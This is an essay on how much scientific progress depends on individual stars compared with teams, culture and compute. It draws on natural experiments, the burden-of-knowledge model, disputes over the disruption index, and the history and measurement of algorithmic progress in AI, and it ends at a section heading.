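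The third paper (2016) compares losing scientists with losing buildings, which is possible because Allied bombing later also damaged some universities much more than others. A department that lost 10 per cent of its scientists produced about 0.2 standard deviations less research, and the damage lasted for decades. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced research by only a quarter as much, and the department recovered. Losing stars did much more harm than losing other scientists, mainly because stars had attracted other good people. So a department can suffer for a generation because it hires less well, even if none of the remaining staff becomes less productive.

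Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patents in the fields of émigré chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists, and found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. Because émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, the economists also used the fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they ended up, to predict which American fields would benefit, and again found a large increase. The growth came from new people whom the émigrés had drawn into the field, while established inventors did not become more productive.

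The arrival of Soviet mathematicians had almost the opposite effect. Before 1992 they had worked largely cut off from the West and become particularly strong in some areas. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many moved to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians in those areas then published less, were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and wrote fewer of the highest-impact papers. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the loss, and there was no sign that total output had grown much.

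Émigré chemists enlarged their fields, while émigré mathematicians mostly displaced people. A plausible explanation is that American universities had a roughly fixed number of jobs for mathematicians in the 1990s, whereas the chemical industry had room to expand in the 1930s and 1940s. The chemists also brought knowledge that few Americans had. If this is right, how much a brilliant newcomer adds to a field's total output depends heavily on how many positions the field can offer, as well as the newcomer's ability. The same reasoning may explain why outsiders rushed into a field after its star died, since the field was crowded and the death opened a place.

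### Does measured ability predict later work?

None of the studies so far measures ability before a scientist becomes successful. That requires a test taken early in life, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a good candidate. Each country sends up to six secondary-school students, who attempt six very hard problems worth 42 points in total. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced what former contestants did later. According to Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World’s Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, the contestants they studied competed between 1981 and 2000, and the medallists who earned doctorates in mathematics were more productive than others with the same degree.

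Each extra point in the competition was associated with roughly 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. A ten-point gap corresponds to about 30 per cent more publications and 55 per cent more citations. Everyone in the sample was among the best young mathematicians in their country, so this is evidence against the common idea that differences in ability stop mattering above some threshold.

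A high score might help someone even if talent didn't matter, by giving them confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaule say they can't test this directly, but when they compared people who had just won a medal with people who had just missed one, they found no clear sign that the medal itself made a difference. Another objection is that competitions reward the wrong skills, but the scores do predict later research, however artificial the problems are. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes Goro Shimura's view that young people who are serious about mathematics "will lose nothing by ignoring" the Olympiad, and he may be right about how to train a mathematician.

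*Invisible Geniuses* also found that contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34 per cent fewer publications and receive 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries who had done equally well. Some people who could have made important discoveries evidently never got the chance to try. This weakens the claim that existing stars are irreplaceable, because not everyone with similar ability becomes a scientist.

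In a 2019 draft, Agarwal and Gaulé wrote that exceptional teenagers have an "irreplaceable ability" to create new ideas. In the published abstract, they wrote only that such teenagers are "especially capable" of advancing knowledge, which is all the data support. Rare ability does not by itself make someone irreplaceable, as the case of Darwin and Wallace shows.

### How much is luck?

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) tried to separate ability from luck by looking at whole careers. Among 2,887 physicists, they found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. If someone writes fifty papers, the first and the last each have a 1 in 50 chance of being the most cited. On this account, scientists often do their best-known work fairly young mainly because that is when they publish most.

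The researchers explain this with a simple model. If c is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years, then

c = Q × p

where p is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from the same distribution for everyone, and Q belongs to the scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. Someone with twice the Q can expect twice the citations from an equally lucky paper. A major success then requires some combination of a high Q, many attempts and a lucky draw. In 2018 several of the same researchers added a complication, finding that a scientist's best papers tend to come close together in "hot streaks", although a streak can begin at almost any stage.

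Q probably measures more than ability. It comes from citations, so it also reflects reputation, good students, a well-equipped laboratory and anything else that stays with a scientist from year to year. The Matthew effect might be expected to make Q rise over a career, but it mostly doesn't. A stable Q could still reflect a constant advantage, such as working in a leading laboratory from the age of twenty-five.

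### From one star to a whole field

Star scientists clearly matter to the people around them. Coauthors produce less after a star dies, doctoral students do worse without good professors, and departments find it harder to recruit. Some stars also keep rivals away, whether or not they mean to. But none of these studies measures whether a whole field would have stalled without its best scientists.

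One reason is scale. After a star's death, outsiders could move into a subfield of 76 papers because neighbouring subfields had plenty of able people to spare. If all the stars in molecular biology disappeared at once, there might not be enough outsiders to replace them. The Nazi dismissals were large enough to be a better test, but many of the scientists survived and carried on working elsewhere, so their fields often kept them even though German departments had lost them.

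The timing of the deaths matters even more. The stars in *Superstar Extinction* died at 57 on average, after publishing about 140 papers that other scientists could still use. The study measures how much the rest of their careers would have helped their coauthors, which may be a small part of their total contribution. Azoulay and colleagues say they can think of no experiment, natural or otherwise, that would capture the full loss. If Darwin had died suddenly in 1860, a similar study might have found that his friends published a few per cent less in the following years, but it could not have shown what would have happened to biology if he had died in 1837.

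## Why do teams now do most research?

Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species* alone, whereas the stars in *Superstar Extinction* had dozens of coauthors on average. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) measured how widespread the shift to teamwork is. They counted the names on 19.9 million research articles, going back to 1955 in science and engineering, and on 2.1 million American patents granted since 1975. They classed any paper or patent with more than one name as the work of a team.

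In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors at the start of the period and 3.5 about forty-five years later, and teamwork grew in 170 of 171 subfields. Expensive equipment may explain part of this growth, but teams also became more common in fields that mostly need little of it. Their share of papers rose from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent in the social sciences and from 19 to 57 per cent in mathematics. Changing customs about who is named as an author may also account for some of the growth, especially in fields with very large teams. The arts and humanities were the exception, with single authors still writing over 90 per cent of papers.

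Citations also shifted in favour of teams. In science and engineering, their papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s a solo author was still more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers, but by the end of the period a team's paper was 6.3 times more likely than a solo paper to reach a thousand citations. Leaving out self-citations reduced the teams' advantage by only 5 to 10 per cent, even though teams have more people to cite their own work.

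This advantage is per paper, not per person. If a team of four writes a paper with 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper, each member's share is about half of what a solo author gets. This doesn't mean teams are wasteful, because their members can work on several papers at once and one important result may be worth more than many minor ones. But the citation advantage doesn't by itself explain why so many scientists stopped working alone.

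### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that teams would become more common as knowledge accumulates, even without a need for shared equipment. Each discovery adds to what the next generation must learn before it can make discoveries. People absorb information at a limited rate, so they must either train for longer or learn a smaller part of the subject. Longer training leaves less time for research, while narrower training means that a project soon needs knowledge its originator doesn't have and someone else must supply.

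In Jones's model, the time a person must train depends on breadth times depth, where depth is the amount of knowledge in a field and breadth is the fraction of it the person learns. If depth doubles and people train for no longer than before, breadth must halve. If one person could once manage a project that draws on a quarter of the field, the same project now needs two people, and it will need four after depth doubles again.

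Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

To test the explanation more broadly, Jones used American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors on a public records website. All three of the trends he expected were there:

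- the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade;
- the chance that a solo inventor would switch fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6 per cent per decade;
- the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.

Many things changed between 1975 and 1999, so Jones also compared inventions from the same period. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more earlier patents behind them had larger teams, and when such a patent had a solo inventor, that inventor was less likely to switch fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

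In 31 of 36 fields, inventors typically obtained their first patent at about age 29, however much there was to learn. Jones argues that this is because people choose their field. If one field required many more years of study for the same income, fewer people would enter it, so training time evens out across fields, and people specialise more in fields with more to learn. This explanation fits the data, but he built the model after seeing the facts, and the inventors whose ages he could find were not a random sample.

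If Jones is right, someone with Lord Kelvin's gifts would now need most of a career just to reach the frontier in all the subjects he worked on. The scarcity of modern scientists with his range therefore doesn't imply that ability has declined. The same mechanism could help explain why each researcher seems to contribute less to economic growth than before.

### Do small teams make the more original discoveries?

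Teams may be necessary but still worse at some kinds of research. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) argued that small teams tend to disrupt science with new problems and ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), drew on more than 50 million teams and found that the difference was larger for higher-impact work.

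They measured this with the disruption index, the same one that researchers have used to search citation records for multiples. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had introduced it in 2017. For a given paper, it sorts later papers into those that cite only the paper itself (N_F), those that cite both the paper and something in its reference list (N_B), and those that cite only its references (N_R). Then

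D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

A negative score marks a paper that develops earlier work. The table shows an invented example and what happens to its score if the paper cites one additional famous paper, or if a database has lost its reference list.

| Same paper, different reference list | N_F | N_B | N_R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.2 |
| One famous reference added | 20 | 20 | 260 | 0 |
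| List missing from the database | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's scientific contribution is the same in every row. The famous reference lowers the score because ten papers previously counted as citing only this paper also cite the famous one, and two hundred unrelated papers are added to the denominator.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that the small-team result comes largely from this effect, because larger teams cite more references. Among 47 million papers, the average score falls steeply as the number of references rises to about 30, then levels off near zero. Most of this fall also appears in randomly shuffled citation networks, which contain no real disruption. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references so that papers by teams of every size had similar numbers, scores rose with team size instead of falling. Petersen, Arroyave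 and Pammolli (2025) had already found that the small-team advantage largely disappears after allowing for reference and citation counts.

Huang and Xie propose a different measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure is also much better at identifying prize-winning papers.

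Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They use the example of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as one. One team first made a condensate from rubidium in 1995. Soon afterwards another made a much larger one from sodium, in work that later earned a share of a Nobel Prize. The sodium paper clearly extended the rubidium result, and it scores −0.55 on the standard measure but +0.61 on the new one.

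This is because the new measure weights obscure references as heavily as famous ones. Suppose a discovery has 40 citations and one of its minor references has only 10. Even if all 10 papers citing that reference also cite the discovery, the discovery's score against it is (10 × −1 + 30 × 1)/40, or +0.5. A long list of minor references can therefore make almost any successful paper look disruptive. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 have positive scores on the new measure.

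This is a serious objection to the new measure, but it leaves part of the 2019 claim unsupported. Among papers with the same number of references, Lin and colleagues find that those by teams, especially teams of ten or more, are more likely than those by single authors to score in the bottom 5 per cent. That is good evidence that large teams write more of the papers that strongly develop earlier work. It doesn't show that small teams write more of the highly disruptive ones, since large teams could write more of both. These studies also can't show what would happen if a laboratory hired another person, because teams of different sizes choose different projects.

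### Has science become less disruptive?

If large teams mostly develop existing ideas, the growth of teams should make science as a whole less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that the disruptiveness of both had fallen sharply since the 1950s, according to The Economist's summary of the study.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traces the decline to the problem in the last row of the table. A plotting error had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1. Most entries with this score have no references in the databases, but when Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. These entries were more common among older work, which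 made the past look more disruptive than it was. Without the entries that scored 1, the decline almost vanishes for papers and shrinks for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, respond that the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, still shows disruptiveness falling by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' main dataset wasn't research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Curious George* picture books, which cite nothing. Of the hundred papers the critics checked, 48 were also in the database Park and colleagues had used, which recorded the references correctly for 45 of them.

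*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Removing every paper with a score of 1 is too drastic, because some of them may really have been disruptive. Park and colleagues say the remaining fall is about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the index isn't very good at identifying Nobel-winning papers. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject it altogether as a measure of innovation. The index is too fragile to be strong evidence on whether teams have made science less original.

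### What does a star add to a weak team?

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) asked how a team's success depends on its individual members. They used 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents to estimate a citation index for each person, taking account of everyone that person had worked with. They then modelled the impact of a team of n people as

impact = βₙ × [(a₁^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the members' indices, and βₙ is the advantage of a team of size n. The exponent ρ determines whose record matters most. At ρ = 1 the expression in brackets gives the ordinary average. Raising ρ moves the result toward the best member's index, and lowering it moves the result toward the weakest member's. Ahmadpoor and Jones typically found values near −1, the value that gives the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest numbers.

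Suppose a star with an index of 100 joins four people with an index of 10 each. The ordinary average rises from 10 to 28, but the harmonic mean rises only to about 12. If someone with an index of 10 joins four stars instead, the harmonic mean drops from 100 to about 36. On these figures, stars usually do better working with each other, and in every field people did tend to work with others who had similar records.

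The result is a little surprising, because the Matthew effect should make a famous coauthor's name count for more. It makes sense if each specialist does a part that nobody else on the team can do, since one bad part can ruin the project. But stars may also save their best ideas for projects with other stars and give routine ones to students. In that case, adding a star to a weak team could help more than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out what weaker members learn and use in later work, which the studies of sudden deaths suggest is important.

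### Would an AI system need a team for the same reason?

The burden of knowledge comes from the limits of human lifetimes and memory. A scientist who masters a subject can't hand that mastery to a student, who has to start from the beginning. A developer can train an AI model on more of the scientific literature than anyone could read in a lifetime, and then copy it. If such a model can really use what it was trained on, it might combine knowledge from many specialities without a team of specialists.

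That would remove only one reason for teams. People also form teams to do more work at once, to check each other and to run experiments. And some knowledge isn't in the literature. Faggin's colleagues needed him because he had a skill that hardly anyone else had, and they might not have learned it by reading more papers.

Some early evidence comes from scientists who use AI as a tool. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who did such research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. We would expect scientists to become project leaders earlier if AI eased the burden of knowledge, but those who were already more productive or better funded may have been quicker to adopt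 it. Most of the papers also predate AI systems that could carry out long research tasks themselves.

For science as a whole, however, Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 per cent smaller and led to 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. A likely reason is that AI tools work best where data is already plentiful, so they draw people towards the same established problems. In Price's model of discovery, crowding like this produces more multiples among the popular ideas and leaves more of the others unfound. But a 5 per cent narrowing is small, and a threefold rise in output could easily outweigh it if AI caused even a modest part of that rise.

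## Has AI advanced through a few breakthroughs or many small steps?

AI's history is short and well documented, which makes it a good test of claims about individuals and groups. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs in which layers of simple units pass numbers to each other. Training adjusts the weights of the connections between units, which set how strongly one unit affects the next. A large network has billions of weights, so its developers need an efficient way to work out which to raise and which to lower.

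### Backpropagation

Neural networks usually learn through backpropagation. A computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. One backward pass does this for every weight. Without backpropagation, the computer would have to change each weight slightly and rerun the network each time, which would take a billion runs for a network with a billion weights.

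*Backstory of backpropagation* traces the chain rule to a manuscript Leibniz wrote in 1676, and argues that control theorists in the 1950s already had nearly the whole algorithm. They used it to calculate how changing a vehicle's controls at one moment would affect its later path. Seppo Linnainmaa wrote down the modern, efficient version in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis that wasn't about neural networks. Paul Werbos developed his own version in 1971, but had trouble publishing it and didn't publish an application to neural networks until the early 1980s. David Rumelhart invented it again in 1982. According to the chronology in *Who invented backpropagation?*, David Parker and Yann LeCun each published related work in 1985. Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams then described the method in *Nature* in 1986, which made it widely known.

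Backpropagation is therefore a multiple discovery, made by at least five people, and the algorithm itself did not depend on any one of them. Hinton has said that he never claimed to have invented it, only to have shown clearly that networks could use it to learn interesting internal representations, meaning useful features that nobody had programmed in (Synced, 2020). Darwin's role was much the same, since others also had the idea of natural selection but he showed how much it could explain.

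Computers had also improved. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that the 1986 experiments ran on machines about 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. Someone with the algorithm in 1965 could have done very little with it.

But slow computers don't explain why the early neural network researchers failed to think of backpropagation. Frank Rosenblatt, who coined the term in 1962, built networks with two layers of adjustable connections, but his units could output only 0 or 1. A small change in a weight usually doesn't change such a unit's output, so calculus can't show which way to adjust the weight. *Backstory of backpropagation* lists bad luck as the first explanation, followed by the belief that real neurons are all-or-nothing. The mathematics was available in a neighbouring field for perhaps twenty years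 before anyone applied it to networks, and another twenty-five or so passed before there was enough data and computing power for backpropagation to beat rival methods at most tasks.

### AlexNet and the transformer

The turning point was a 2012 competition to identify objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, that he had built with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton. Its five guesses for each test image left out the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Within a few years almost everyone in the field had switched to neural networks, which makes AlexNet one of the best examples of three people changing the direction of a science.

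Krizhevsky's team had competition, though. LeCun had been building the same general kind of network since the late 1980s. In Switzerland, Dan Cireşan and his colleagues were already training these networks on graphics chips, and in 2011 they won a contest to recognise traffic signs, making fewer mistakes than people did. If Krizhevsky had not entered the ImageNet contest in 2012, somebody else would probably have had a similar success within a year or two. The ImageNet collection of labelled photographs may have been harder to replace. Fei-Fei Li's group had spent years assembling it, with the help of tens of thousands of online workers who checked the labels.

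The transformer has a stronger claim to be a decisive idea. Its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, so it can't begin a step until it has finished the one before. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, in which each position in the text takes information directly from the other positions that are relevant to it. During training, a computer can process all the positions at once, which suits graphics chips well. Eight researchers at Google published the design in June 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, with a note that they had contributed equally and that the order of their names was random.

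Here too, others were close. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to an older kind of translation network in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that also processed all the words at once, though it combined attention with a different mechanism. So two companies dropped word-by-word reading at almost the same time, but only Google's team saw that a system could rely almost entirely on attention. No one knows how long someone else would have taken to see this, but a year or two seems more likely than ten, since the remaining step was to remove a component and test the result, and several well-funded groups were running experiments of that kind.

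### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. In his view, this helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. His examples include chess, where programs that searched deeply through possible moves beat those built around human strategy, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If Sutton is right, AI researchers' insights into particular problems have mattered less than the falling price of computation, which is mostly the chip industry's achievement.

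The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year that the successful systems still contain a lot of human ingenuity. The networks behind AlexNet, for instance, have a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. People were still contributing insight, but they had moved it from the details of the task to the design of the network and the choice of training data.

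Some evidence also suggests that better methods have kept pace with better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, cites Katja Grace's survey of several areas of computing, including chess and Go. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware and mostly came in small increments. She warned that these figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to measure areas where progress has been fast. Another group ran modern programs for solving logic puzzles on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on modern computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

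Sutton could accept all of this, because better search is the kind of general method he recommends. His essay is persuasive about which insights last, but it doesn't show that computing power makes insights unnecessary. Researchers still have to discover general methods that use a lot of computation well, and backpropagation took them decades and several attempts.

### Measuring the steps

For language models, researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress came from better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of text it learned from:

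L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, a total that researchers call "compute". Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make N and D count for more each year, at a steady exponential rate, and looked for the rate that best fitted the data.

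Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At roughly this pace, training would have become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period, and they attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to this growth. They estimate that the transformer made training 7.2 times more efficient (with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

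Ho and colleagues assumed a smooth rate of improvement, so their overall estimate can't show whether progress was smooth, even though it seems to favor small steps. They also say that their method is unsuited to measuring individual innovations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the gains mainly to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains predicts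 a factor of 21.7, so several of the improvements evidently solved the same problems.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The figures in the table come from extending these trends to the compute that large models used in 2023. Since the gains multiply, the shares are calculated from their logarithms.

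| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second row refers to DeepMind's 2022 correction of a formula that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. The formula had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. By these estimates, two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains, and both help much more when a developer has a lot of compute, so someone training small models would have seen far slower progress.

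The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations and the table describes models trained with more than 100,000 times as many. The total also depends on where the trend stops. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho notes that extending the same comparison to 10²³ operations gives a gain of over 20,000. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs. Some of the gain of 352 may therefore come from the thousands of people who tuned the transformer rather than the eight who invented it.

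Neither study separates better methods from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress, but acknowledged that he lacked detailed evidence. Patel and Han provided some evidence in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on different combinations of publicly known model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

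This is compatible with a huge gain from the transformer, because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, already used it. The later data gains came largely from filtering web pages more carefully, which is work that rarely makes anyone famous. These gains may be smaller for large models, which can tolerate more low-quality text. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to model design matter because they stop large training runs from failing, a benefit that experiments with small models can't detect.

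Ho is now less confident in his original number. He guesses that training becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, with a range of 2 to 50, and describes one criticism of his earlier statistics as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The pace of progress is therefore very uncertain, but its sources are a little clearer. Since 2012 there seems to have been one very large change in design, many smaller ones and a lot of work on data, and much of the benefit came only as companies bought more chips.

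However, the people responsible for a large share of the gains aren't necessarily hard to replace. The 2022 correction contributed a factor of 3.7, but any company about to spend millions of dollars training a model had a good reason to check the formula, so somebody would surely have noticed the mistake before long.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

How long rivals take to match a leading developer is one indication of how replaceable it is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about the method and hid most of the model's working. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless previewed a reasoning model that November and released a full one, R1, on 20 January 2025. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced its own the same day. R1 was an open model, meaning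 anyone could download its weights. *How far behind are open models* puts the delay between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A lag of a few months can therefore still be a noticeable difference in ability.

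Open models probably lag by more than four months in practical work. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Some of this difference may arise because testers run open models through outside companies that don't always set them up properly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

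All these gaps are much shorter than the decades that separated Mendel from his rediscoverers. But they don't show how long the discovery would have taken without OpenAI. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, which avoids a lot of wasted effort, and can often train its model on the leader's output. The leader may also have had the result for months before releasing it.

Open models match each advance fairly quickly but have not overtaken the leaders, so something other than secret ideas probably keeps the leaders ahead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models on a broad test of knowledge with each model's compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the top models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance.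 The compute behind the best model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared by the whole field were worth a factor of 7.5.

Some companies got far more out of their compute than others. Microsoft's estimated efficiency was about 60 times that of small developers, but it specialised in small models that learned partly from text written by larger ones, so other companies' compute may explain some of its advantage. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency made about 41 times better use of compute than one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute. Their data end before reasoning models became common, so this conclusion may not apply as well to newer methods.

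### Meta's bet on individuals

Meta had plenty of compute but still fell behind. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025, it paid about $14 billion for a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including several who had worked on o1. The press reported that some of their pay packages exceeded $100 million. Meta evidently believed that a few dozen new hires could make a difference that its thousands of existing staff could not.

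Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In Epoch AI's table it scores 155.1, compared with 155.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 155.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both released two months earlier. These scores are too uncertain to rank the three reliably. Two weeks after Muse Spark, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2. Meta had come close to the leaders within a year of starting to hire, but had not passed them.

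We would expect roughly that result if the recruits were very good, but also if they weren't exceptional. Meta spent around $70 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, reorganised its AI teams and gained close ties to a major supplier of training data, all at about the same time. It also started hiring just after an unusually bad result, when some recovery was likely whoever was in charge. Nobody can observe what Meta would have released in 2026 with the same chips and its old staff.

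Even if the recruits were responsible, they may have contributed knowledge more than ability. Someone who worked on o1 knows which approaches failed, and that can save a new employer months of experiments. The recruits resemble the émigré chemists of the 1930s in this respect. The companies they left kept improving their models, which suggests that other people could take over their work, but the models might have improved faster if the recruits had stayed.

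The salaries are also weak evidence, because a company pays for an advantage over its rivals. If a three-month lead is worth billions of dollars, a researcher who can provide it is worth hundreds of millions to an employer, even if the field would otherwise have reached the same result three months later.

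## How much of a mind's power comes from the culture around it?

Meta's recruits may have been valuable mainly for what they had learned at other companies. Much the same may be true of anyone who does impressive work, since experts learn nearly everything they know from other people. If most of a mind's power comes from its culture, an AI system that could outthink any individual might still achieve little on its own.

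Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives the example of the bone-tipped arrows that hunter-gatherers made in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and a small mistake could spoil the result. It's hard to believe that any one hunter worked all this out, but each generation could start from the best arrows of the last.

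Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna call a society that learns in this way a "collective brain". On their account, new ideas come mostly from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three things that affect how fast this happens: how well connected people are, how accurately they copy each other and how varied their ideas and practices are. People don't need to understand why a technique works, as long as they can tell which version works best and copy it.

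This is a modern form of the social theory of discovery, and its supporters sometimes overstate it. Muthukrishna (2026), in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, writes that we would have discovered evolution through Wallace even if Darwin had never been born. That may be true of the bare principle of natural selection, but Wallace had no equivalent of Darwin's book. Muthukrishna also compares innovators to single neurons. Losing one neuron makes no noticeable difference to a brain, but when star scientists died suddenly, their coauthors published less for years afterward.

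### How a population can lose skills

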